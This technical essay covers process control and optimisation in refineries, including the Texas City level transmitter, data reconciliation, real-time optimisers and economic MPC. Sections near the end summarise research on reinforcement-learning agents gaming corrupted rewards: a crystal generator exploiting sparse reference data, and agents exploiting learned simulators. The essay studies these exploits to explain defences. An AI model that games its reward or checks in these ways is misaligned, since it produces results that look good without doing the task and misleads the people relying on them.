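In 2009, Sourander and colleagues went beyond simulation by testing a system on a working unit at Neste's refinery in Naantali, Finland. They falsified the analyser results to imitate faults that normally occur there, and the system chose among prepared responses. According to Jämsä, it performed as required. The test is good evidence that the system can handle faults its designers had in mind, but weaker evidence that it can handle others.

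Such a detector must also identify which sensor is wrong. *Data based fault tolerant model predictive control of a complex industrial dearomatization* warns that attributing a fault to the wrong variable could be catastrophic. In the heater, a temperature of 498 °C and a feed of 59 t/h contradict each other, but the error could equally be in the temperature sensor or the feed meter. A system that wrongly attributed it to the meter would estimate the true feed at 49 t/h and let the controller keep raising the feed.

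### Comparing instruments with one another

A plant can reduce this ambiguity by measuring the same thing more than once. A high selector passes on the highest of several readings, which suits a temperature that must not go too high. If one of two thermometers freezes at 498 °C, the selector switches to the working one as soon as the tube is hotter than that, and the controller stops at 500 °C. The selector can't help if both thermometers read low. It also passes on the reading of any thermometer that fails high, and the feed then falls needlessly. Noise has a similar but smaller effect, since if each of two thermometers has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the higher reading is on average 0.56 °C too high.

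With three thermometers, the controller can use the median. From readings of 495, 500 and 501 °C, it takes 500. If one sensor fails in any way, the median still lies within the range of the other two readings. But the median can be wrong if two or more sensors are faulty, which is a danger when a technician has calibrated them all from the same wrong figures. Using the median can also hide the first failure, so unless a disagreement between sensors raises an alarm, the plant may run for months with one failed sensor and no protection against a second failure.

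Data reconciliation compares different measurements by means of physical laws. At steady state, the mass that enters a unit must equal the mass that leaves it. Suppose a column splits 100 t/h of feed into 60 t/h of light product and 40 t/h of heavy product. The light product's meter develops a fault and reads 54, while the other two are correct. The readings then fail to balance by

100 − 54 − 40 = 6 t/h.

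Suppose the feed meter has a typical random error of 2 t/h and each of the two product meters has one of 1 t/h. Reconciliation finds the corrected flows that balance exactly with the smallest sum of (correction / typical error)². This divides the gap among the meters in proportion to the squares of their typical errors, here 4 : 1 : 1.

| | True flow | Reading | Reconciled flow |
|---|---|---|---|
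| Feed | 100 t/h | 100 t/h | 96 t/h |
| Light product | 60 t/h | 54 t/h | 55 t/h |
| Heavy product | 40 t/h | 40 t/h | 41 t/h |

The reconciled flows balance perfectly, but two good readings have become worse and the bad one has barely improved. Reconciliation gives better estimates on average when the errors are only random, so engineers first test for gross errors. Here, random errors alone would typically produce a gap of √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4 t/h. A gap as large as 6 t/h would occur by chance only about once in seventy times, so one of the meters is probably faulty, though engineers can't identify which one from the mass balance alone.

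An energy balance can identify the faulty meter. Suppose the light product goes on to a cooler that has to remove 42 megajoules from each tonne, and the cooling water carries away 2,520 megajoules an hour. The light product's flow must then be 60 t/h. That flow also closes the mass balance, so the light product's meter is the faulty one.

Reconciliation misses errors that cancel. If the feed meter and the light product's meter both read 6 t/h low, the mass balance still closes. A leak looks the same as a faulty meter. While a vessel is filling, inflow should exceed outflow, so the calculation has to allow for what accumulates inside.

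### When the oxygen analyser fails

A sensor failure can upset control even when it is correctly detected, because it changes the problem the controller must solve. Qin and Badgwell recount a 1988 simulation by Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann of a regenerator, the part of a catalytic cracker that burns carbon deposits off the catalyst. The controller adjusted two oil flows and the air supply to manage the flue gas's composition and temperature and the catalyst bed's temperature. Then the oxygen analyser failed, which left the controller with only the two temperatures to control.

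The bed and flue-gas temperatures respond to the controller's moves in almost the same way, so controlling them separately takes very large moves. In an invented example, changes u and v in two flows alter the bed temperature by u + v and the flue-gas temperature by u + 1.02v. To raise the bed temperature by 1 °C without changing the flue-gas temperature, the controller needs u = 51 and v = −50. With moves this large, a small error in the model would push both temperatures far from their targets.

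The simulated controller included a supervisor that detected this condition and, following a preset priority, controlled only the flue-gas temperature. With the supervisor turned off, the controller made erratic and unacceptable moves after the same failure. Engineers can test the full control problem at the design stage, but twenty controlled variables can drop out in about a million combinations, so the check has to run at every cycle.

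### The level transmitter at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces it to a distillation tower that overfilled while people were running a start-up. The accident shows how badly a faulty reading can mislead a control room even when no optimiser is exploiting it.

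The tower was 52 metres tall, and its level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom. The transmitter measured the apparent weight of a body hanging in the liquid. As the level rises along the body, buoyancy reduces that weight. Once the body is fully submerged, its apparent weight depends only on the liquid's density. The operators filled the tower past that point and then heated it. Hot liquid is less dense and provides less buoyancy, so the level reading fell while the tower filled.

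| Time | Transmitter reading | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

Investigators later tested the transmitter. When fully submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water, but only 78% in a liquid 0.55 times as dense, which was the density at the base of the tower when the tower overflowed. Its calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid, and technicians did not normally receive the sheet.

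The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the falling reading seemed right. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded during the night, but its worn parts had jammed, and the operator took its silence as confirmation. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. An earlier safety review had ruled out overfilling because of the transmitter and alarm, yet neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments. Another alarm, on the drum that received the overflow, was on the list. Technicians tested it every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a rod, which could not reveal that the float had a hole and would no longer float.

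The transmitter would have passed most of the checks described so far. Its reading stayed within range and kept changing in the direction expected from experience. Two more transmitters with the same design and calibration would have given similar readings. A pressure gauge at the base would have been more useful, because it responds to the weight of all the liquid above it.

A material balance would also have exposed the fault. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, and a faulty flow meter showed 4,100 leaving through a valve that was actually shut. Even on those figures, the tower was gaining about 2,000 barrels every three hours while its level appeared to fall. The control system did not calculate this balance, and it displayed the flows in and out on separate screens. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found many other causes, including budget cuts, understaffing, an operator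 who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the lack of an automatic shutdown on high level.

### Corrupted reward channels

The reward of a reinforcement-learning agent also comes from an instrument of some sort, and it can be wrong in the same ways. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a mathematical form. Each state s of the world has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns it into what the agent observes:

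observed reward = C(s, R(s)).

In states where the sensor works correctly, C returns the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. Random noise averages out over repeated visits, but this error doesn't, because it is the same every time.

They prove that if the corruption can take any form, no agent can do well in every case. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world that looks identical to the agent. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. Both readings could be correct, or the robot could be in the mirror world, where the true rewards are 0 and 0.4 and corruption makes them look like 1 and 0.6. Showering loses the robot 0.4 per step in the mirror world, and baking loses it 0.4 in the original one. Choosing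 by coin toss loses it 0.2 on average in either. No strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum, and the theorem extends this to the general case. The heater's bias update has the same ambiguity on a small scale.

The designer therefore has to know something in advance. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are definitely uncorrupted, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that the number of corrupt states elsewhere has a known maximum. They also consider a simpler assumption, that the observed reward is never off by more than a fixed amount, but all their examples violate it, as would a frozen thermometer. Even with the first two assumptions, and in environments chosen to be easy, agents that use Bayesian reasoning to allow for corruption can do almost as badly as possible.

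Richer data can sometimes solve the problem. If the agent can learn a state's value from a source other than the reward it observes there, an error in that reward need not mislead it. At Texas City, flow meters elsewhere on the unit could have provided this second source. Everitt and colleagues also study quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. If 100 states score well and 5 of them are corrupt, an agent that maximises may choose a corrupt one, while an agent that chooses at random has a 5% chance of doing so. This works only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and it gives up some reward when no states are corrupt.

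### Withholding reward where the references are sparse

Another natural response to an unreliable reading is to ignore it. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues found that this can create a new exploit in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (October 2026). They trained a model to propose new crystals that are reasonably stable. A crystal tends to break up into other known materials if some combination of them, made of the same elements, has a lower energy. The reward therefore compared each crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy known combination. When few people have studied a set of elements together, there are few known materials to compare against, and almost any crystal looks stable. The comparison is then outside its valid range, much like the level transmitter in the flooded tower.

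The policy soon exploited this by moving towards compounds of lithium and oxygen with falsely low energies while the reward had no upper limit. When the researchers capped the reward, the policy drifted to other poorly studied combinations, where the cap was easy to reach. They then withheld the reward from any crystal with fewer than 12 suitable reference materials.

The training method compares the crystals in each group of 16 attempts, making those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Crystals without a reward were left out of the comparison, so training never made them less likely. Their share rose from 19% to 58% over the run. Nearly all the growth came from single elements in new packings, such as magnesium atoms in an arrangement that the reference data didn't contain. A standard benchmark counted these as new materials, and they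 made up 53.5% of the model's apparent successes. Dropping the tube's temperature from the heater's controller would have a similar effect, because that temperature could no longer count against any of the controller's actions.

Penalizing every single-element crystal reduced such crystals to 0.4% of the successes, while the share of crystals without a reward stayed near 20%. The benchmark's success rate rose from 13.4% for the original model to 45.5%. In an earlier exploit in the same project, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 12% to 60% despite a KL penalty that limited how far the policy's choice of elements could shift.

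The researchers checked some of the successes with density functional theory, a slower standard method of computing energies. Where references were plentiful, it confirmed 63 of 67 stability claims. For 21 crystals with sparse references, its energies agreed with those of the faster method, but it could not settle whether the crystals were stable because its reference list was missing the same competing materials. Agreement between the two methods could not reveal any error they shared, just as agreement between identically calibrated transmitters cannot reveal a shared calibration error.

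Prakash and colleagues also tried penalising every crystal that had sparse references. The success rate was then 33.6%, compared with 45.5% for the single-element penalty. Most of the difference consists of crystals whose stability the available references cannot establish. Counting only crystals with plentiful references, the single-element penalty produced about 870 successes out of 2,500 proposals, and the blanket penalty about 810.

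## Setting economic targets with an imperfect model

An optimiser with accurate sensors and well-chosen measurements can still choose the wrong operating point if its prices or its model of the plant are wrong. This is true of both the MPC layer, which usually computes its steady-state targets by linear programming, and the real-time optimiser, which uses a nonlinear model.

### Targets that jump between corners

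Suppose two furnaces share 100 t/h of feed and neither can take more than 80 t/h. A tonne through the first furnace is worth 1 unit of money. A tonne through the second is worth v, which differs slightly because the yield differs. With feeds x₁ and x₂, the linear programme is to

maximise x₁ + v·x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100, with x₁ and x₂ each between 0 and 80.

| Value of v | Profit at (20, 80) | Profit at (80, 20) | Optimum |
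|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 100.8 | 100.2 | (20, 80) |
| 0.99 | 99.2 | 99.8 | (80, 20) |

A 2% fall in v moves 60 t/h of feed from one furnace to the other, and the move raises profit by 0.6%. Both solutions are optimal for the given objective, but the objective leaves out the cost of moving. A furnace that suddenly loses three quarters of its feed can upset the equipment downstream for hours. If the change in v was only noise in a yield estimate, the plant gains nothing from the move.

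The jump happens because a linear programme has its optimum at a corner. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, explains that a new cost coefficient tilts the lines of equal profit, and enough tilt makes a different corner optimal. A new limit can have the same effect. In one of the paper's diagrams, a tightened limit cuts off the best corner, and the optimiser then moves a variable in the opposite direction from before. In a real plant, that might mean less feed or more steam. The cause can be hard to find on a large unit. For example, the controller of the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia has 64 controlled variables and 44 variables that it either adjusts or measures as disturbances.

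Noise can also move the targets without any change of corner. If a controlled variable equals g·u + b, where u is a flow and b is the bias update, then holding it at its limit requires

u = (limit − b)/g.

Any noise in b therefore moves the flow's target by the size of the noise divided by g. In the heater, each tonne of feed adds 2 °C, so a 1 °C error moves the feed target by 0.5 t/h. If each tonne added only 0.2 °C, the same error would move it by 5 t/h. In *Performance Analysis of LP-MPC Cascade Control Systems*, Nikandrov (2007) simulated a system with two inputs and two outputs, where noise in one output made the other output's target fluctuate 2.4 times as much. Nikandrov suggested that noise might also make the solution switch between corners in larger problems, but left this for later work.

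There is some evidence of this from working plants. Kozub (2002), in *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis. Industrial Perspective*, examined two weeks of data from a commercial controller with 18 controlled and 10 manipulated variables. Only five or six of the controlled variables were being pushed to a limit. The rest floated between their limits, and their targets tended to be noisier than the variables. Kozub, an engineer at Shell, thought this noise mattered little for a variable that stays between its limits, but wanted engineers to watch for variables that switch erratically between floating and sitting at a limit. Nikandrov reports that Kozub also noted that the set of manipulated variables at their limits can change unexpectedly often, and doubted that real disturbances were the reason.

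### Ways to steady the targets

A quadratic penalty replaces the jump with a gradual shift. Suppose the plant prefers to send 50 t/h to each furnace, and the objective charges 0.001m² for shifting m t/h from the first furnace to the second. The optimiser then maximises

(v − 1)m − 0.001m²,

which gives m = 500(v − 1). When v falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the split goes from (45, 55) to (55, 45), so 10 t/h changes furnace instead of 60. The plant pays for this if the difference in value is real. With v permanently at 1.01, a shift of 30 t/h would earn an extra 0.3 an hour, and the penalised optimiser collects only 0.05 of it. It goes all the way to the corner once v reaches 1.06.

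Another remedy is a threshold that lets the optimiser change its targets only for a predicted gain of at least 1 unit an hour. The optimiser then ignores the 0.6 in the table, but it also ignores any lasting difference between the furnaces of less than about 1.7%. Limiting the size of each move causes delay. At 2 t/h per one-minute cycle, the full transfer takes half an hour. This hardly matters when a price has changed, but it matters a good deal when the optimiser is lowering a target because the plant has crossed a limit, so moves back towards safety need a looser restriction. Filtering the prices and the bias update causes a similar delay.

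Sometimes the remedy is to change the controller's structure. In one of Nikandrov's simulations, the targets kept chattering because the linear programme limited an output that the MPC layer below was not controlling. Running the programme at every cycle instead of only at steady state steadied the targets, but the plant still responded poorly. Adding the output to the controlled variables worked better.

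### Why a perfect fit can give the wrong optimum

A real-time optimiser usually refits its model to the latest steady readings, then maximises the profit the model predicts. This is called the two-step method. According to Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, it is the most common steady-state method in commercial optimisers and possibly the only one.

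A small example shows how the method can fail. A plant has one setting, u. Its output is 2 + 2u, each unit of output sells for 1, and running the plant costs u². Then

profit = 2 + 2u − u² = 3 − (u − 1)²,

so the best setting is u = 1, with a profit of 3. The engineers' model leaves out the constant and takes the output to be θu. It matches the measured output exactly when θ = (2 + 2u)/u. The optimiser then maximises θu − u², which gives

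next u = θ/2 = 1 + 1/u.

| Run | Present u | Present profit | Fitted θ | Next u | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3.333 | 1.667 | 2.778 | 2.556 |
| 4 | 1.667 | 2.556 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Eventually | 1.618 | 2.618 | 3.236 | 1.618 | 2.618 | 2.618 |

The plant starts at its true optimum, and the optimiser moves it away. It settles at u = 1.618, where u = 1 + 1/u, and permanently loses 0.382 of profit. By then the model predicts both output and profit exactly and shows no further improvement to make, so nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

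The model matches the plant's output at the operating point where it was fitted, but its slope is wrong. Because it treats the whole output as proportional to u, it predicts 3.236 more output for each extra unit of u, when the plant delivers only 2. Optimisation depends on slopes, and a fit at a single operating point doesn't test them. Fitting two points at once would have exposed the error, since no line through the origin passes through both (1.5, 5) and (1.7, 5.4). Câmara and colleagues note that commercial packages don't fit several data sets at once.

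Forbes and Marlin proposed a criterion for such models in the 1990s. As Bonvin (2011) states it in *Real-Time Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, a model is adequate if the optimiser can stay at the plant's true optimum once it gets there. The model in the example fails this test because no value of θ both fits the measured output and keeps the optimiser at the true optimum, u = 1. The measured output there is 4, so fitting the model gives θ = 4, which moves the optimiser to u = 2. Setting θ = 2 would keep it at u = 1, but the model would then predict only half the measured output. Chachuat, Srinivasan and Bonvin (2008), in *Model Parameterization Tailored to Real-time Optimization*, attribute the difficulty to the fitting step, whose aim may have nothing to do with profit or limits. They write that it is "anybody's guess" where the two-step method ends up when the model's structure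 is wrong.

The lost profit is often small, because profit is nearly flat close to its peak. In the example, an error of 0.618 in u costs 0.618², or 0.382, and an error of 0.1 would cost only 0.01. An error in the position of an active constraint costs more. Chachuat and colleagues cite an analysis showing that, for small errors in the model's parameters, failing to correct the constraints loses profit in proportion to the error, while failing to correct the slopes loses profit in proportion to its square. A missed constraint can also be a safety problem. It therefore makes sense to correct the predicted limits first with a bias update, which is already common practice.

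An imperfect model can be enough when constraints determine the optimum. Bonvin compared methods on a simulated batch reactor whose model had the wrong reactions. Refitting the model's two rate constants left a large loss of profit. Keeping the original rate constants and correcting only the constraints recovered most of the lost profit.

### Modifier adaptation

When the optimum lies away from the limits, the slope needs a correction too. Modifier adaptation supplies one without refitting the model. At the present setting uₖ, the optimiser compares the slope of the plant's profit with the slope of the model's profit and adds the difference to the objective:

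corrected profit(u) = model profit(u) + λ(u − uₖ),

λ = plant slope at uₖ − model slope at uₖ.

It corrects each limit the same way, with a bias for the value and a second term for the slope. If the procedure settles at some setting, the corrected profit must have zero slope there. The corrected slope equals the plant's slope at that setting, so the plant's slope is also zero. With limits, the argument extends to the usual conditions for a constrained optimum. The model's parameters can be quite wrong, as long as the slopes are right.

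In the example, θ stays fixed at 3. The model's profit 3u − u² has slope 3 − 2u, and the plant's profit has slope 2 − 2u, so λ = −1 for every u. The optimiser maximises 3u − u² − u, apart from a constant, and reaches u = 1 in one step. Any other θ gives the same answer, because λ = 2 − θ cancels the error.

One step is enough here only because the model has the right curvature. Suppose it took the cost to be cu² instead of u². The same calculation then gives

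next u = present u + (1 − present u)/c.

With c = 2, each run halves the distance to the optimum, but with c = 0.4, each run overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Taking half of every computed step would fix this by shrinking the distance to a quarter each time. If c is negative, however, the model's profit has no peak, and correcting its slope won't create one. *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* (Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats correct curvature at the plant's optimum as essential in a model, and its accuracy otherwise as unimportant.

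The idea goes back to 1979, when P. D. Roberts added a slope correction to the two-step method. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, trace how later researchers dropped the fitting step and extended the correction to limits. They also note that large steps reach the optimum sooner but are more likely to break a limit on the way, and that the theory guarantees the right answer only once the procedure has settled.

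### What it costs to measure a slope

No instrument reads the slope of a plant's profit. The plant has to try another setting, wait until it is steady again and compare:

slope ≈ (profit at u + h − profit at u)/h.

If the random error in each profit figure has a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope estimate from a test step of h has a standard deviation of about 0.07/h. For a step of 0.1 that is 0.7, which makes the estimate useless near the optimum, where the true slope is close to zero. A larger step reduces the effect of noise but measures the average slope over a longer stretch of the curve, which in the example makes the estimate too low by h. The best compromise is a step of about 0.27, with a typical error of 0.38. That error shifts the chosen setting by about 0.19 and reduces profit by about 0.035, much less than the 0.382 that the two-step method loses.

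This is worthwhile with one setting. With n settings, the optimiser needs n slopes, and must measure them again whenever the feed or the weather changes. The olefins plant in Beaumont has about 50 targets. If the plant took four hours to settle after each change, testing them one by one would take more than eight days, and the first slopes would be out of date before the last was known. Câmara and colleagues found that, for this reason, almost no one in industry uses such methods. Optimisers can avoid some of the testing by reusing earlier operating points, but when measurements are noisy, points that are close together give a poor estimate of the slope.

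For some processes, engineers can avoid both estimating slopes and repeating the optimisation. Bonvin describes a one-tonne industrial polymerisation reactor. Earlier calculations had shown the form of the best temperature profile, so the engineers only had to choose the time of one switch. At the best switching time, the temperature would just reach its limit at the end of the batch. The engineers adjusted the time from batch to batch until this happened. The third batch took 35% less time than the plant's usual batches.

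### The Williams–Otto reactor

Researchers often compare these methods on the Williams–Otto reactor, a simulated process from 1960. In the simulated plant, A and B form C, then C and B form the products P and E, and P and C form a waste, G. The model leaves out C and has two reactions instead of three, a mismatch that no choice of rate constants can correct. The optimiser sets the flow of B and the temperature. Bonvin shows that on this reactor the two-step method misses the plant's optimum and modifier adaptation reaches it.

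In *Comparison of Modifier Adaptation Schemes in Real-Time Optimization*, Gao, Wenzel and Engell (2015) studied how well modifier adaptation copes with noisy profit figures. They compared four ways of getting the slopes, each with up to 40 trials of the plant, and repeated the noisy case 100 times.

| Source of the slopes | Trials to get near the optimum without noise | Result with noise |
|---|---|---|
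| Differences between recent settings | 8 | About 20% of runs had not settled after 40 trials |
| The same, with a strict bound on the slope's error | 14 | Narrower oscillation around the optimum; 5 runs failed |
| Direct search for the corrections, without computing slopes | 25 | Did not converge to the optimum |
| A quadratic surface fitted to selected past settings | 7 | All runs reached the optimum within 14 trials |

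Near the optimum, the first method takes such small steps that noise hides the differences between measurements, and the settings zigzag. Loosening the bound in the second method cut the number of trials it needed without noise from 14 to 6, but made it more sensitive to noise. The method that fits a quadratic surface does best because it averages over more data and makes a test move when the existing points leave a direction unexplored. Gao, Wenzel and Engell had helped develop that method, and the test had only two settings and no changing disturbances.

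Noise can reverse the ranking of the basic approaches. Chachuat and colleagues mention a study that scored methods on both speed and sensitivity to noise. By that measure, the plain two-step method could do better than one that corrects slopes.

### An audit of two refineries

Câmara and colleagues studied two commercial two-step optimisers, from different vendors, in use on crude distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. The performance figures come from one of them, whose model has about 100,000 equations. It ran 1,000 times in three months, and the model-fitting step converged in only 59.7% of those runs.

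Because the model describes a settled plant, the optimiser first has to decide whether the plant is steady. One test in this package compares two measures of variation over a window of readings. The first is s², the ordinary variance, and the second is d², the average squared change from one reading to the next. For random scatter around a fixed level, d² is about twice s². For a slow drift, successive readings lie close together, so d² is small. The test calls a signal steady when d²/s² exceeds a critical value. But the package also let its users enter a tolerance τ, which changes the ratio to

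max(d², τ)/s².

With a large enough τ, almost any signal passes the test. Suppose a drifting flow has s² = 1 and d² = 0.1, and the critical value is 1.6. The flow fails, but with τ = 2 the ratio becomes 2 and it passes.

On 23 days of data for eight signals, the original test hardly ever found the plant steady, and the version with the refinery's tolerances found it steady almost all the time. The original test wrongly rejected stretches that looked steady to the eye, because the control system smooths signals before storing them, which makes successive readings artificially similar. The version with tolerances reacted late to changes and passed data from unsteady periods to the steady-state model. Users also chose which signals to test and what share had to pass, so in effect they defined what counted as steady.

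Eleven of the fitted parameters described the crude oil, which changed about once a week. Yet many of the estimates commonly shifted by as much as 20% from one run to the next, typically within an hour and a half. The fitting step was probably misreading noise and model errors as changes in the oil, so the next optimisation responded to changes that had not happened.

The usual measure of success did not reveal any of this. It compares the profit that the model predicts for the new settings with the profit it calculates for the present ones. This predicted gain was positive in every converged run, with a median of just 0.01%. It could not have been negative, because an optimiser that can keep the present settings never chooses ones with a lower predicted profit. Câmara and colleagues therefore also compared the profit calculated at the start of each run with the profit predicted by the previous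 run. The median difference was negative, meaning that the calculated profit was below the prediction in at least half of these comparisons.

Likewise, the first run in the worked example predicts that profit will rise from 3 to 4, but at the next run it is 2. The refinery's result is harder to interpret because profit can fall short of the prediction and still be no lower than under the old settings, conditions may have changed between runs, and both figures are the model's estimates rather than measured profit. Alternating periods with and without the optimiser would have measured its value directly. Still, the predicted gains were so small that many of the moves were probably responses to noise.

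A sensible response is to test each result before using it. Besides the usual check that the plant is still steady, Nikandrov lists checks that its limits have not changed and that the predicted gain is large enough to matter. If a solution fails a check, the whole solution should be rejected, because making only some of a coordinated set of moves can be worse than making none.

### Using up the stock before the horizon ends

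The optimisers described so far look for the best steady state. Some newer controllers, known as economic MPC, instead maximise profit directly over the next few hours. They can increase profit by varying how the plant runs, for example by using more power when it is cheap. But the profit calculation covers only those few hours, so it gives no value to anything left in a tank at the end.

Suppose a plant holds 60 tonnes of an intermediate product. The upstream unit makes up to 20 t/h of it at $30 a tonne, and the downstream unit turns up to 20 t/h into a product that sells for $50 a tonne. The controller plans six hours ahead, in which time the plant can sell 120 tonnes for $6,000. If the plant makes all 120 tonnes of intermediate in that time, the cost is $3,600 and the profit is $2,400. If it empties the tank and makes only 60 tonnes, the profit appears to be $4,200. The extra $1,800 is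 the cost of refilling the tank, which the plan omits because it falls after the six hours.

Keeping the tank warm costs a little, so the plan uses the stock first and postpones production. The stock runs out well before the six hours are up. The controller shuts the upstream unit for an hour and replans over a new six-hour horizon, and the new plan again allows the tank to be empty at the end. After three hours the tank is empty. If the upstream unit has to stop for three hours of maintenance twelve hours after the first plan, the plant has nothing to sell. By the time the maintenance comes within the horizon, the tank has been empty for hours and the upstream unit has no spare capacity to refill it. The plant saved $1,800 by not making 60 tonnes but loses $3,000 in sales, which leaves it $1,200 worse off than if it had kept the stock.

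Terminal conditions prevent this by attaching a requirement or a value to the state at the end of the plan. The simplest is a terminal constraint, such as requiring at least 60 tonnes in the tank, so that every plan must replace what it uses. This is safe but rigid, because if a breakdown leaves only 50 tonnes, the controller has to cut sales to rebuild the stock within six hours, even if no one needs the extra stock.

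The alternative is to give each remaining tonne a terminal value. At $40 a tonne, emptying the tank saves $30 a tonne in production cost but loses $40 in terminal value, so in normal operation the controller keeps the stock. During a breakdown it still sells from the tank, because the $50 sale price exceeds the terminal value. The terminal value has to lie between $30 and $50, or the controller can exploit it like any other badly set price. At $25 the controller runs the tank down as before, and at $60 it stops selling and fills the tank.

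A longer horizon also helps, but it requires more computation and relies more on distant predictions. Conventional MPC largely avoids the problem because its targets are steady states, in which a tank gains as much as it loses. Terminal conditions also need updating. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) points out that engineers usually compute them in advance for one setpoint, although setpoints change unpredictably during operation.

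### Agents that exploit a learned simulator

Some reinforcement learning closely resembles the two-step method. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and risky, so researchers often fit a simulator to recorded data and train the agent inside it. Training then optimises the agent against the whole simulator, including its errors, much as it optimises a language model against a reward model.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the time the player survives. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the simulator at its most predictable, the agent averaged 2,086 in the simulator and 193 in the real game, slightly less than random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator's predictions more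 random, so these tricks no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the agent scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753.

A more targeted defence is to charge the agent for going where the simulator is unreliable. *MOPO*, a 2020 method by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, trains the agent on

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × estimated model uncertainty.

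Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 6. With λ = 1, the familiar action scores higher, 9 to 8, but with λ = 0.5 the unfamiliar one does, 11 to 9.5. If the uncertainty term bounds the effect of the simulator's errors, the penalised score can't exceed the reward the agent will actually get. *MOReL*, by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, instead ends a simulated run with a large penalty when several simulators' predictions of what happens next differ too much.

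The weak point is the estimate of uncertainty, which usually comes from an ensemble of simulators fitted to the same data. In the two-step example, suppose engineers fit ten models of the form θu to slightly noisy readings at u = 1 and get values of θ between 3.9 and 4.1. At u = 2 the models predict outputs between 7.8 and 8.2, but the true output is 6. The predictions are close together because all ten models omit the same constant, so a penalty based on their spread would barely discourage the move.

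Later work found that these penalties had partly been solving a different problem. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the true one, and existing methods failed completely when they should have improved. To stop errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps at a time and use a learned estimate of the value of everything that follows. Some states occur only at the last simulated step, so training never checks their estimated values, and the agent learns to head for the states whose values are far too high. These estimates play the same role as the tank's terminal value, except that training sets them and nothing corrects them. The uncertainty penalty had been the only thing holding them down, and it disappears when the simulator is accurate. Sims and colleagues instead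 made the value estimates themselves conservative, and their method kept working as the simulator improved.

Better simulators have since made the approach far more capable. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a Minecraft agent entirely inside a simulator learned from recorded play (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The agent then mined diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of actions. They also penalised the agent during training for departing from a policy that imitates the recorded players, which kept it closer to situations the simulator had data for.

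## Ranking constraints instead of weighting them

In the worked examples so far, at least one operating point always satisfied every limit. Real plants sometimes have no such point, and the controller must then break a limit. With the ranked constraints that vendors introduced in the 1980s, the controller uses priorities, instead of weights in a single objective, to choose which limit to break.

### When the limits conflict

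Suppose the heater's owner signs a contract to process at least 52 t/h while the heater is burning a fuel that keeps the tube 4 °C cooler than usual, at 396 + 2F. A feed of 52 t/h then puts the tube at exactly 500 °C, which satisfies both the contract and the temperature limit. When the heater later returns to the old fuel, the tube temperature goes back to 400 + 2F. The temperature limit now allows at most 50 t/h, so no feed can satisfy both the limit and the contract.

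A controller can always keep its own flows and setpoints within sensible limits, because it sets them directly. Qin and Badgwell point out that it can't always do the same for temperatures and purities, since a large disturbance may need more correction than the flows can supply. The controller can also lose the use of a flow because a valve is already fully open or an operator has taken over. It may then have only three flows with which to hold four temperatures, which is generally impossible.

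When the limits can't all be met, a program that treats every limit as absolute has no solution. DMC-plus, for example, requires quantities that accumulate, such as tank levels, to settle in its steady-state plan. If a large disturbance makes that impossible, the controller shuts off with a warning.

### A compromise that depends on the thermometer's units

To get an answer anyway, engineers can let the controller break limits and penalise each breach. With equal weights on the squared breaches, and profit left out for simplicity, the heater's controller minimises

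(400 + 2F − 500)² + (52 − F)².

The minimum is at F = 50.4 t/h, where the tube is at 500.8 °C and the contract is 1.6 t/h short, so the controller has broken both limits. If an engineer switches the temperature readings to Fahrenheit, every breach of the temperature limit becomes numerically 1.8 times as large, and its square 3.24 times as large. The minimum moves to about 50.14 t/h, although the heater and the contract haven't changed.

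| Rule | Feed | Tube temperature | Contract shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal squared penalties, Celsius | 50.4 t/h | 500.8 °C | 1.6 t/h |
| Equal squared penalties, Fahrenheit | 50.14 t/h | 500.3 °C | 1.86 t/h |
| Temperature ranked first, either unit | 50 t/h | 500 °C | 2 t/h |
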